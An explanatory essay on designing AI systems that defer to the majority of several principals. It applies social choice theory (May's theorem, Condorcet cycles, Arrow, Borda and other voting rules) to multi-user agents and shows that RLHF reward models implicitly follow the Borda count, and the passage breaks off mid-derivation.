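# Building an AI System That Follows the Majority of the People It Serves

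## Principals, preferences and what it means to defer to a majority

Majority deference is a design for AI systems that serve several people at once. When those people disagree, the system does what most of them prefer, even if it would otherwise have chosen something else. A team that shares one AI agent (a program that takes actions by itself, such as booking rooms or editing files) needs some design of this kind. A company that trains one chatbot on the judgments of thousands of people who have never met also needs one, though the need is less obvious.

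Social choice theory studies how to turn many individual rankings or judgments into one collective decision, and its modern form dates from the economist Kenneth Arrow's work in the 1950s. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that AI developers should draw on this theory instead of improvising. Gabriel (2020), however, doubts in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that adding up individual views can settle whose views should count, or how to measure and combine them. Anyone who wants a system to follow the majority has to answer those questions before collecting votes.

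### Five people and one agent

A principal is a person or body on whose behalf an AI system acts. A person can have something at stake without being a principal. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, treats the other party to a negotiation as a non-principal. Claude should be honest and considerate toward that person without representing their interests. Claude's principals also do not have equal say. Claude should generally trust Anthropic most, then the businesses that build products on the model, then the users. Majority deference applies when several principals have the same standing and none of them can overrule the rest.

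Take a committee of five members who share one agent and must choose among options A, B and C.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | A | B | C |
| Two | B | C | A |

A preference here is a ranking of the options from best to worst, and the profile is the list of all five rankings. An aggregation rule turns a profile into one choice, one ranking for the whole group, or one lottery, which is a random draw among the options with set odds. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* uses the standard names "social choice function" for a rule that picks a single winner and "social welfare function" for a rule that ranks all the options.

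In this profile the majority is easy to read off. Three members against two prefer A to B, the same three against two prefer A to C, and all five prefer B to C. An agent that defers to the majority therefore does A, and if A becomes unavailable it does B. (Other profiles are less kind, since with three or more options the majorities can run in a circle.)

A ranking doesn't show how strongly someone prefers one option to another. A utility does, by giving each option a number. Suppose each of the three gives A a 10, B a 9 and C a 0, while each of the two gives B a 10, C a 5 and A a 0. The rankings are the same as those in the table, and the majority still picks A. But the totals are 30 for A, 47 for B and 10 for C, so a rule that adds up utilities picks B. The results differ because majority rule ignores how strongly people feel, and here three people would barely notice a switch to B while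 two would be very glad of it. Adding utilities takes this into account, but it assumes that one member's 10 means the same as another's.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to a deeper assumption, common among AI researchers, that a single number can represent how good an outcome is to a person. They argue that people build their preferences out of reasons and values, and that some values do not trade off against each other on one scale. A ranking requires less than a utility, but the objection still partly applies, because a committee member who finds A and B incomparable has no order to report.

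Three more terms concern the agent. A belief is something the agent takes to be true with more or less confidence, for instance that the fourth member probably prefers B. A policy is its rule for choosing actions or outputs, which may include random choice. Deference means acting on the principals' choice even where the agent would otherwise have chosen differently. For example, an agent whose own assessment favours B defers if it does A because the principals chose A. If its assessment also favours A, an observer can't tell from the action whether it would have deferred in a disagreement.

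*Aligned with Whom?* (2022) offers a more modest standard than majority deference. It defines a socially aligned system as one whose choices respect the social preferences that people can clearly establish. These preferences form a partial ordering, which leaves options unranked where society disagrees. For the committee, that standard rules out C whenever B is available, because all five members prefer B to C, but it does not rank A against B. Majority deference also decides these disputed cases, so all its hard cases involve overriding someone's preference.

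### Combining wishes in training and in use

People's wishes can enter at two different moments, one of which is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the dominant method of this kind, people compare possible outputs of a model, developers fit a scoring function to the comparisons, and further training pushes the model toward outputs that score well. The people comparing outputs usually don't know one another or the eventual users. They don't vote on users' future requests, so the training has to generalise from their comparisons. The developer decides whether to apply a deliberate aggregation rule to their disagreements. In the basic version that Conitzer and colleagues describe, each prompt goes to a single evaluator, and any combining of judgements happens implicitly when the developer fits the scoring function. They propose giving the same outputs to a jury and applying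 an explicit rule to its rankings.

The other moment is when the system is in use. The committee's agent then has a short list of known principals, a particular decision and, if someone arranges it, actual votes. Current systems are an awkward fit for this situation. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that developers train language models on conversations with one user, and that the interfaces they evaluated had no separate slots for different users. Requests from different people therefore arrive as one block of text with names attached.

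Yang and colleagues tested 26 models in simulated workplaces and compared how accurately they carried out instructions when users' requests were compatible and when they conflicted. Conflict lowered accuracy for nearly all the models. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86 to 62 percent. Stronger models lost less accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94.2 to 86.8 percent, and GLM-5.3, which had the best average over the whole benchmark, fell from 94.2 to 91.2 percent. These figures bear only indirectly on majority deference, because the test determined the correct answer by rank and not by counting votes. For example, a chief executive's order to stop a project overrode an engineer's request to continue. The results still show that keeping track of who asked for what is a skill in itself, and that models vary widely in it.

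The two moments can also conflict. Suppose most of the people whose judgments shaped the model disliked options like A, and a majority of the committee then votes for A. For Claude, Anthropic has settled the order of precedence in layers. Businesses can adjust the model's behaviour within limits that Anthropic sets, and users can adjust it within limits that the business allows. A committee of users with that agent would therefore be deciding within limits already set by Anthropic and the business.

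### Votes cast, inferred and predicted

Votes can come from three sources. The most direct is the members themselves, who can rank the options or choose between two, though their votes still depend on how they understood the question. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, whose annotators were told to rank responses solely by their own opinions and preferences. Other projects give annotators a rubric, so their votes show what they think the rubric requires.

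The agent can also infer votes from behaviour, using what economists call revealed preferences, the preferences that a person's choices seem to show. Behaviour is plentiful, and nobody has to fill in a ballot. But what people do may not show what they prefer, which *Aggregation* calls the inversion problem. Its example is a smart pantry that infers that someone wants Doritos because they eat them every time they are on offer, when the person would rather eat better and gives in to habit. Doctors' prescriptions change over the working day as the doctors tire, and a system that learned from them would treat the effects of fatigue as medical judgment. Gabriel adds that many different sets of goals fit the same behaviour equally well, so inferring preferences requires contestable assumptions about how rational people are. Gabriel also notes that rare situations, including emergencies, leave little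 behaviour to learn from.

Finally, a model can predict votes that a person has neither cast nor hinted at. Conitzer and colleagues sketch a method in which a developer trains a model to take a description of an evaluator and a possible response, and predict the rating that evaluator would give. The developer then writes many descriptions that together represent the population, runs the model on each, and applies a voting rule to the predicted ratings. This could happen during training or every time a user sends a request. The method includes people whom nobody could practically have asked, but it only predicts what the majority would choose.

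The source matters more when the margin is narrow. In the committee, A leads B by three to two. If the agent misreads one of A's supporters, perhaps because that member chose something like B for years when A was too expensive, it will count three to two for B. The vote between B and C is unanimous, so the agent could misread two members and still get the right answer.

Even if every vote is recorded correctly, it is still unclear what the agent should count. Gabriel distinguishes a person's instructions from the intentions behind them, and both from what the person would want if rational and informed. If a member ranked A first because of an outdated price list, the agent could count that ballot or the ranking the member would have given with current prices. Counting informed preferences would avoid some mistakes, but it requires a filter between what people say and what is tallied, and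 whoever designs the filter gains some power over the result.

### Who counts

Which option has a majority can depend on whether the voters are only the committee's members or everyone the decision affects. The five members prefer A to B by three to two. If the decision also affects four employees who all prefer B, then B wins by six to three among all nine people. Both counts are correct, and no aggregation rule can choose between them, because a rule can be applied only to a list of voters that has already been chosen.

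Developers face the same choice on a larger scale. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model, on human comparisons. Its paper on the model, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), acknowledges that the model reflects the preferences of the labelers OpenAI hired and, less directly, those of the customers whose prompts it used. Those customers may want things that their own users do not, such as more time spent on a platform. The paper also names the wider population that the model may affect, and it does not claim that labelers, customers or the researchers themselves are the right source of preferences.

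Conitzer and colleagues start instead with everyone the system will affect. Ideally, all of them would have a say. Since asking everyone is rarely feasible, a developer could draw a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect representatives or delegate their votes. Small children would need someone to speak for them.

Which of these groups is the right one depends on what the votes are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three possible roles for annotators, the people paid to compare outputs. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. The designers should then hire people who think like them, and may overrule anyone who doesn't. Annotators may instead provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Expertise matters for questions of fact, while for community opinion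 the annotators should resemble the community, and the percentages matter more than a bare yes or no. Or annotators may hold authority, like a small legislature whose verdict gives developers a reason to act because of who its members are, whether or not the verdict is correct. This last role requires that annotators be selected randomly or representatively and that the developer agree to be bound by their verdict.

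Majority deference makes most sense when votes are read as authority. On the extension reading it comes close to a sham, and Coyne's account of InstructGPT illustrates why. OpenAI used 75 percent agreement with its own researchers as a soft cut-off in choosing labelers, which was consistent with its stated aim of aligning the model to the researchers' preferences. But a majority among people selected for agreeing with the researchers is poor evidence of what any wider public wants. Filters can make a majority unrepresentative without anyone intending it. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes collecting comparisons from ordinary users instead of paid experts, which is cheaper and reaches the people who actually use the system. Because users have no obligation to answer carefully, it also proposes estimating the quality of each user's answers and filtering the data accordingly. This is sensible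 quality control, but if the comparisons are treated as votes, it excludes some of the voters.

The composition of the pool matters in a way that simple arithmetic can show. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, one in which 80 percent prefer option A and one in which 20 percent do. Overall support is 50 percent. A model that got both groups exactly backwards would still match the overall figure perfectly, so success with the whole population does not establish success with any part of it. Now let the first group's share of the pool be $w$ instead of one half. Support for A becomes

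$$0.8w + 0.2(1 - w) = 0.2 + 0.6w,$$

which passes 50 percent exactly when $w$ does. Recruit 70 percent of the annotators from the first group and A wins with 62 percent; recruit 30 percent and it loses with 38. No one has changed their mind.

Real pools of raters differ a good deal. The Community Alignment project hired 3,603 people living in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Chatbot Arena, a public website, collects votes from whoever comes to compare models, and HH-RLHF comes from crowdworkers playing the part of users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined all three datasets for sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user, because human judges are commonly thought to reward it. The data did not support a general preference for agreement. Where the preference appeared, it was confined to particular mixtures of claims, users and instructions to annotators.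 This fits the idea that a model would learn different things from different electorates, but it cannot prove it, because the datasets also differ in topic.

### Wanting and believing

Even once the voters, the votes and the rule are settled, an agent can act on the majority's choice for two different reasons. Suppose the committee has voted for A and the agent is working on it. The agent may want A for itself, even if it learned to want A from the committee, or it may aim only to do what the group wants and currently believe that this is A. Both kinds of agent behave the same way on the day of the vote. If one of A's three supporters later moves to B, the majority moves too, and the second kind of agent has every reason to switch once it learns of the change, while the first has none. The second kind can still behave badly, however, because its beliefs about what the group wants can be badly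 wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a joke in which humans celebrate building an AI that optimises their preferences instead of its own, and the AI replies that it will tile the universe with paperclips in its best guess at their favourite colour.

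## Majority rule with two options and with more

An agent that defers to the majority needs a definite result, which counting votes provides when there are two options. With three or more, the majorities can contradict one another, and the agent then needs a rule beyond majority rule to choose an option.

### Two options

In 1952 Kenneth May proved that simple majority rule is the only rule for two options that meets four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out. The rule must give a result for every possible combination of votes (universal domain). It must treat voters alike, so that swapping two voters' ballots changes nothing (anonymity). It must treat the options alike, so that if every voter reversed their vote, the result would reverse too (neutrality). If option A is ahead or tied and a voter switches to A, A must win (positive responsiveness).

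The proof for five members starts with the case where A has three votes and B has two. By anonymity, it doesn't matter which members cast them. Suppose the rule made B the winner. By neutrality, A would win with two votes. A member who switched from B to A would then raise A's total to three and make A lose, which violates positive responsiveness. Now suppose the rule declared a tie. By neutrality, it would also declare a tie when A has two votes and B has three. The same switch would leave the tie in place, which also violates positive responsiveness. So A must win with three votes and, by positive responsiveness, with four or five. By neutrality, B also wins with three or more votes.

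Every other rule breaks at least one of the conditions. If the chair has two votes, anonymity fails. If a plan needs four votes out of five to go ahead, neutrality fails, because the rule favours leaving things as they are. People sometimes want this bias, as with the presumption of innocence, and a committee might sensibly require four votes before its agent deletes anything. If neither option can win without four votes, a three-to-two split counts as a tie, and positive responsiveness fails.

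May's conditions leave out how much each member has at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that a rule which maximises total utility must weight each vote by the voter's stake, the difference in utility between the two options. In the earlier example with utilities, three members would each lose 1 if the group switched from A to B and two would each gain 10, so B wins the weighted vote 20 to 3. Weighting votes this way violates anonymity and requires someone to measure the stakes. May's theorem also doesn't show that majorities tend to be right, which Condorcet's jury theorem addresses.

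### Condorcet winners and cycles

With three options, "what most people want" has more than one meaning. The simplest method, plurality, counts only first choices. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34 of 100 voters rank X first and Z last, 33 rank Y first, and 33 rank Z first. X wins under plurality even though the other 66 voters all rank it last.

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet compared the options two at a time. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Y is the Condorcet winner among the hundred voters, beating X by 66 to 34 and Z by 67 to 33. A is the Condorcet winner in the five-member committee, where three members rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, because it beats both B and C by three to two.

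Each of these comparisons is a vote between two options, so May's theorem supports each one separately. But the results may not form a consistent ranking. Suppose one of A's three supporters moves C from last place to first and changes nothing else.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | A | B | C |
| Two | B | C | A |
| One | C | A | B |

The member who moved still prefers A to B, so A beats B by three to two. Only that member prefers C to B, so B beats C by four to one. But that member and the two who favour B all prefer C to A, so C beats A by three to two. This is a majority cycle, and the committee has no Condorcet winner. Whichever option the agent carries out, a majority would prefer another. An agent that switched every time a majority preferred another option would keep going from A to C to B and back to A.

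Voting in stages hides the problem but doesn't solve it. If the committee compares A with B first, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If it starts with C and A, C wins and then loses to B. The option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order chooses the outcome. An AI agent that puts questions to its principals one by one may well be the one setting the order.

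### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved that this difficulty goes well beyond pairwise voting. He looked for a rule that turns a profile into a ranking for the whole group and meets five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives in their modern form:

- *Unrestricted domain:* the rule works for every profile, however the members rank the options.
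- *Social ordering:* the result is always a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto:* if every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- *Non-dictatorship:* there is no member whose preferences the group's ranking always follows, whatever the others want.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives:* the group's order of A and B depends only on how the members order A and B. If they change their minds only about C, that order stays as it was.

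With three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority voting fails only social ordering. It gives a result for each pair in any profile, follows unanimous preferences, has no dictator, and compares A with B without reference to C.

Arrow later defended the social ordering condition on the ground that a collective choice shouldn't depend on the path that leads to it, as it does when a committee whose majority preferences form a cycle votes in stages. Relaxing the condition slightly doesn't help much. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that if the group's strict preferences must be consistent but its indifference need not be, the only rules that meet Arrow's other conditions give each member of some set a veto. Arrow also required a rule to work for every combination of individual preferences, a condition called unrestricted domain, because people choose a rule before they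 know one another's preferences. The developer of a shared agent also has to choose a rule before knowing the users' preferences.

Independence is the condition people usually propose to relax. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that AI alignment methods based on rankings must weaken it to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes. The economist Eric Maskin calls the condition unjustifiably strong. In *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem* (2024), he argues that the impossibility disappears once independence is suitably modified, even with May's conditions and a weak consistency condition added.

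Another response is to change the ballot. Prasad, in a talk at the 2019 EA Global conference in London, defended approval voting, in which members mark every option they would consent to and the option with the most marks wins. Suppose two of three friends prefer pepperoni pizza to cheese but would eat either, while the third eats only cheese. Cheese wins with three approvals to pepperoni's two, even though the majority prefers pepperoni. Prasad argues that approval voting extends May's conditions to many options and satisfies independence. It avoids cycles because members don't rank the options. But it satisfies independence only if people keep the same standard of acceptability when the menu changes, and someone who would accept cheese when the only alternative is pepperoni might stop accepting it once mushroom is available. An agent that ordered cheese would also override the preference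 of two of the three friends. Approval voting measures what people will accept, which may be more useful to know, but this is a different aim from following majority preference.

### Copeland and ranked pairs

Several voting rules choose the Condorcet winner whenever there is one but differ in how they handle cycles. Copeland's rule scores each option by its head-to-head wins minus its losses. In the original committee, A scores 2, B scores 0 and C scores −2, so A wins. In the cycle, every option has one win and one loss, so all three tie at 0, as they would in any three-option cycle. Copeland's rule can therefore help with a cycle only when there are at least four options, and even then it doesn't always. Felsenthal (2010) nevertheless judged Copeland's rule and Kemeny's rule the two most desirable of 17 procedures for electing a single candidate.

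As Endriss (2021), in *Voting Rules and Characterisation Results*, points out, Copeland's rule uses only the information about which option beats which, while ranked pairs also uses the size of each majority. It works through the majorities from largest to smallest and keeps each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already in place. On the committee's cycle it runs as follows:

1. B's majority over C is the largest, at four to one, a majority margin of 0.6. The rule fixes B above C.
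2. A's majority over B and C's majority over A are both three to two, a margin of 0.2. Neither has priority, so the committee needs a tie-break.
3. If A over B goes first, the ranking becomes A, B, C. The majority for C over A would now complete the cycle, so the rule discards it, and A wins.
4. If C over A goes first, the ranking becomes B, C, A. The rule now discards the majority for A over B, and B wins.

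Ranked pairs thus eliminates C, and the tie-break chooses between A and B. Kemeny's rule also leaves A and B tied. It selects the ranking that agrees with as many of the members' pairwise preferences as possible. Five members and three pairs make 15 such preferences, and the rankings A, B, C and B, C, A tie for the most, with nine each.

Endriss (2024), in *Voting Rules*, notes that most natural voting rules can end in a tie and need a tie-breaking rule, such as a random draw or alphabetical order. Tie-breaking rules can violate May's conditions. Alphabetical order breaks neutrality because it favors A for its name, and giving the most senior member a casting vote breaks anonymity. A coin toss respects both conditions, but the same votes can then produce different actions on different days. Maximal lotteries make chance part of the voting rule itself instead of adding it only to break ties.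 Exact ties become rare as the group grows, so this is mostly a problem for small committees. They would do well to agree on a tie-breaking rule before they vote, since otherwise the agent will have to pick one, and its choice may decide the outcome.

### The Borda count

The main rival to Condorcet's approach comes from his contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda. With three options, each member's first choice gets two points, the second one point and the last none, and the option with the most points wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes an equivalent count, which adds up all the votes an option receives across its head-to-head contests. With $n$ members and $k$ options, dividing the points by the highest possible total gives the Borda score:

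$$\text{Borda}(x) = \frac{1}{n(k-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\text{number of options that member } i \text{ ranks below } x\right).$$

An option's score is how often a member prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative, averaged over all members. In the cycle, A gets five of ten possible points, B six and C four, so their scores are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. B wins without a tie-break.

Borda's result is harder to defend for the original committee, where A gets six points, B seven and C two. B wins even though A is the Condorcet winner and the first choice of three of the five members. Borda's defenders, who include Donald Saari and Michael Dummett, reply that the size of each victory should count, and B loses to A by only one vote but beats C five to nothing. Mathias Risse and Steven Brams side with Condorcet, and the dispute remains open.

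Ranks don't reliably measure how strongly people feel, though part of the Borda count's appeal is that they seem to. In the earlier utility example, the Borda winner, B, also had the highest total utility. But suppose the three had given A a 10, B a 1 and C a 0, and the two had given B a 10, C a 9 and A an 8. The rankings are the same, so B still wins the Borda count, but A's total utility is now 46 and B's is 23.

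The Borda count also breaks independence. Suppose the two members who favour B rank A second instead of last. Nobody has changed their preference between A and B, but A now beats B by eight points to seven. If that new ranking is their honest view, they can make B win by pretending to like A least. Gibbard's theorem shows that nearly every voting rule is open to this kind of strategic voting. The result also depends on which options are listed. Without C, A beats B by three points to two. Adding C makes B win, even though every member of the original committee likes C less than B. An agent that drafts the options for its committee could therefore change the winner without casting a vote.

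The original committee seems to me a decisive case against always using the Borda count in an agent meant to follow the majority, because the agent would override three of the five members even though there is no cycle to resolve. The count is easier to defend as a way of resolving cycles. The economist Duncan Black proposed using it only for that, choosing the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise.

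The choice of voting method can determine the winner, even among sensible methods. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest majority, A over B, and B wins. Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first choices, which is C, and A then wins. The Borda count gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so C wins.

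### When cycles cannot arise

Black proved in 1948 that majority voting never produces a cycle when preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged in a line so that each member has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it on either side. Black also proved that, with an odd number of members, the median member's favourite is the Condorcet winner. Suppose the committee is setting a monthly spending limit for its agent, and the members' favourites are 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 dollars. A limit of 300 beats any lower limit because the three members who want 300 or more prefer it, and it beats any higher limit because the three who want 300 or less prefer it. Arrow's theorem does not rule out these results, because they apply only to single-peaked preferences, whereas the theorem requires unrestricted domain.

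With three options, a quick test is whether there is an option that nobody ranks last, because the option in the middle of the line can't be anyone's least favourite. The original committee passes because nobody ranks B last. The line runs A, B, C, and the median member's favourite is A. In the cycle, each option is somebody's least favourite, so no arrangement works. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, makes the same point about Condorcet's three-voter version.

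Several theorists have suggested that discussion may help, because a group that talks a decision over can come to agree on what the decision is about, and so on how to line up the options, even if its members still want different things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments that recorded people's preferences before and after deliberation are consistent with this, though the evidence is still thin. In other decisions, such as dividing money, the options can't be lined up this way. Suppose three self-interested people must split 300 dollars. A split of 150, 150 and 0 loses to one of 0, 200 and 100, which the second and third people prefer. That loses to 100, 0 and 200, which the first and third prefer. And that loses to the original split, which the first and second prefer.

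### How often cycles arise

Classical estimates assume impartial culture, under which each member is independently and equally likely to hold any ranking. Three members and three options allow 216 profiles, of which 12 (5.6 percent) are cyclic. That share rises with more members, but for three options it never reaches 9 percent. The number of options matters much more. Garman and Kamien conjectured in 1968 that the chance of a Condorcet winner falls to zero as options multiply, and a proof followed in 1971. In 2022 Lisa Sauermann found the exact rate of decline for odd numbers of members. For five members the chance shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2/3}$, where $n$ is now the number of options, so having eight times as many options reduces the chance to about a quarter of what it was.

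Impartial culture is a poor description of real people, who tend to agree about a good deal. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, replace it with a more flexible assumption, the Luce model. Each possible response from a language model has a positive weight. A member's first choice is a random draw in which heavier responses have better odds, the second choice is a similar draw from the remainder, and so on down the ranking. With at least three members, the probability of a cycle somewhere among $n$ responses satisfies

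$$P(\text{cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. As $n$ grows, a cycle becomes practically certain.

This result holds when the number of responses grows and the number of people stays fixed. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) reports it as a result about a growing pool of annotators, and that version is false. Under impartial culture with three responses, the chance of a cycle stays below 9 percent however many people vote. Under the Luce model with unequal weights, adding people to a fixed set of responses makes cycles disappear, because a large enough electorate will prefer the response with the greater weight in every pair. This also explains why small departures from impartial culture may make cycles much rarer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. A slight shared leaning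 decides every contest in a large electorate, but chance still has a lot of influence among five people.

The theorem is about random rankings, and Liu and colleagues did not measure how often real annotators' preferences form cycles. It assumes that each member has a strict ranking of all the responses, drawn independently from the same distribution, and that the weights stay within fixed bounds as responses are added. If the weights run from 1 to 9, a member prefers the best response to the worst 90 percent of the time. Such bounds may be reasonable for competent answers to a question of opinion, but they fit badly when one answer is correct and most of the others are gibberish. The constants also depend on the bounds and on the number of members, so "practically certain" may require a very long list of responses.

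A cycle among some responses isn't necessarily a problem for an agent that has to choose only one. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats them all. The agent needs only a Condorcet winner, but Liu and colleagues prove that under the same assumptions the probability that one exists also tends to zero, at Sauermann's rate up to logarithmic factors. The result still holds if some people don't fit the model; in a committee of five, for example, one member can have any preferences.

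The number of options depends partly on which differences count. Dong and colleagues' main finding is that the more finely a scoring function fitted to human comparisons can distinguish responses, the more preferences it may have to fit that no single set of scores can match. A coarser function hides some of these conflicts by treating different responses as the same, but it loses information. Similarly, when a committee cuts hundreds of possible plans to three, cycles become less likely, but whoever draws up the shortlist decides which differences the members can vote on.

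## How standard preference training treats disagreement

A developer who trains a model on human comparisons usually doesn't choose a voting rule, but the training method applies one anyway. Under idealised conditions that rule is the Borda count, so the model can learn to favour an option that most of the group ranks below another. The rule can also change with seemingly minor choices, such as how many people label each comparison.

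### From comparisons to a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with people's comparisons of a model's responses. For InstructGPT, each labeler ranked four to nine responses at a time, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine responses gave 36 comparisons.

The scoring function that the developer then fits to the comparisons is called a reward model. The fit usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of someone preferring response $x$ to response $y$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

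$$P(x \succ y) = \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

If two options have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored option a 73 percent chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95 percent chance. If A and B are the only options and three of five members prefer A, the best-fitting gap is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41.

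To find the scores, the developer minimises the logistic loss, which adds up one penalty for every comparison:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big).$$

The penalty is large when the rejected response has the higher score, and it shrinks towards zero as the preferred response's score rises further above the other. Minimising the total penalty gives the scores under which the annotators' answers are most likely.

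The last step changes the policy, which here means the probabilities with which the language model produces each response. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the goal for a single prompt as

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy $\pi$'s responses. The second penalises drift from the base model, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the probabilities have moved. A larger $\beta$ weakens the penalty, allowing stronger optimisation.

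Bradley-Terry fitting treats a split among annotators as noise around one shared standard. A 60 to 40 split could come from five people who are all unsure, or from three who firmly prefer A and two who firmly prefer B. The reward model can't distinguish these cases, because its input includes the prompt and the response but not the annotator. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of the customers come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. Most users gain slightly, but the poorer students may not find out how they could afford college.

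A vote between the two kinds of answer would have given the same result, so this is a problem for majority deference as much as for the training method. The fitted scores always agree with the majority when there are only two options, but they can disagree with it when there are three or more.

### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation behind this result to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who wrote before Bradley and Terry.

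The ideal conditions are that the developer has unlimited data, compares every pair equally often and can set each response's score freely. Let $p(x,y)$ be the share of members who prefer $x$ to $y$. The loss is then

$$L(r) = -\sum_{x \ne y} p(x,y) \log \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big).$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. Because $p(x,y)$ and $p(y,x)$ add up to 1, this condition simplifies to

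$$\sum_{y \neq x} p(x,y) = \sum_{y \neq x} \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big).$$

The left side is the Borda score of $x$ multiplied by the number of other options. Adding one half, which equals $\sigma(0)$, to both sides turns the right side into $f(r(x))$, where $f(t) = \sum_y \sigma(t - r(y))$ and the sum covers every option, including $x$. The function $f$ is the same for all options and always rises with $t$, so an option with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted score.

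The fitted scores can go against a majority because the equation requires them to reproduce each option's average success against the others, but not the result of any particular contest. In the original committee, three members rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. The Borda scores are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C. With C's fitted score set to zero, A gets 1.24 and B gets 1.55, so B scores about 0.31 higher than A even though three of the five members prefer A to B.

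| Contest | Share of members | Share implied by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted averages are correct, since A wins 60 percent of its contests on average in both columns and B wins 70 percent. But the fitted scores reverse the result between A and B, implying that 58 percent of the committee prefers B when only 40 percent does. No set of scores could match all three contests, because B would have to score far above C to match its unanimous win, while A would have to score slightly above both to match its narrow wins.

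*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same profile, with colours in place of letters, and calls the outcome counterintuitive. Others defend the outcome. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the Borda count rewards broad acceptability and penalises divisive options, and nobody in the committee ranks B last. Critics reply that this favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

The result also depends on which comparisons the developer collects. Responses usually come from a language model that produces some of them more often than others, and each response then counts in proportion to how often it turns up as an opponent. Against C, B does 40 percentage points better than A. Against A and B, counting a response's comparison with itself as a tie, A does 10 points better than B. If $c$ is C's share of the sampled responses, B comes out ahead only when

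$$0.4c > 0.1(1-c),$$

that is, when C makes up more than a fifth of the sample. If the model produces C only one time in ten, the same five people with the same preferences train a reward model that puts A first.

### Near-duplicate answers

This kind of imbalance is easy to create by accident with language models, since they tend to produce the same answer in many wordings. Suppose the developer's list has one wording each of A, B and C, so that C is a third of the list and B wins. If the developer adds three more wordings of A, and members are evenly split among wordings of the same answer, C falls to a sixth of the list and A takes the lead. Adding three wordings of B instead would also reduce C's share to a sixth and put A ahead of B.

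Voting theorists call near-identical options clones. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding them doesn't change which distinct option wins, and the Borda count lacks this property. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to catch, and the distinction between a paraphrase and a different answer isn't always clear.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) addresses the problem by changing the weights in the loss. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that places similar responses close together in a space, then weights each response by how much of the space is closer to it than to any other response. A response with many close neighbours gets little weight, so ten paraphrases together count for about as much as one answer. If people's preferences change smoothly across the space, adding a near-copy barely changes the other responses' scores.

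The method needs a measure of distance, and the choice of measure partly determines the winner. If the measure gives A, B and C each a third of the space, B wins. If it gives C only a tenth, A wins. The weights keep the result stable however many paraphrases the developer adds, but they don't make it follow the majority.

### How optimisation magnifies a small gap

A gap of 0.31 sounds minor, but the policy step can turn it into a near-certainty. If the developer could set the probability of every response directly, the best policy would be

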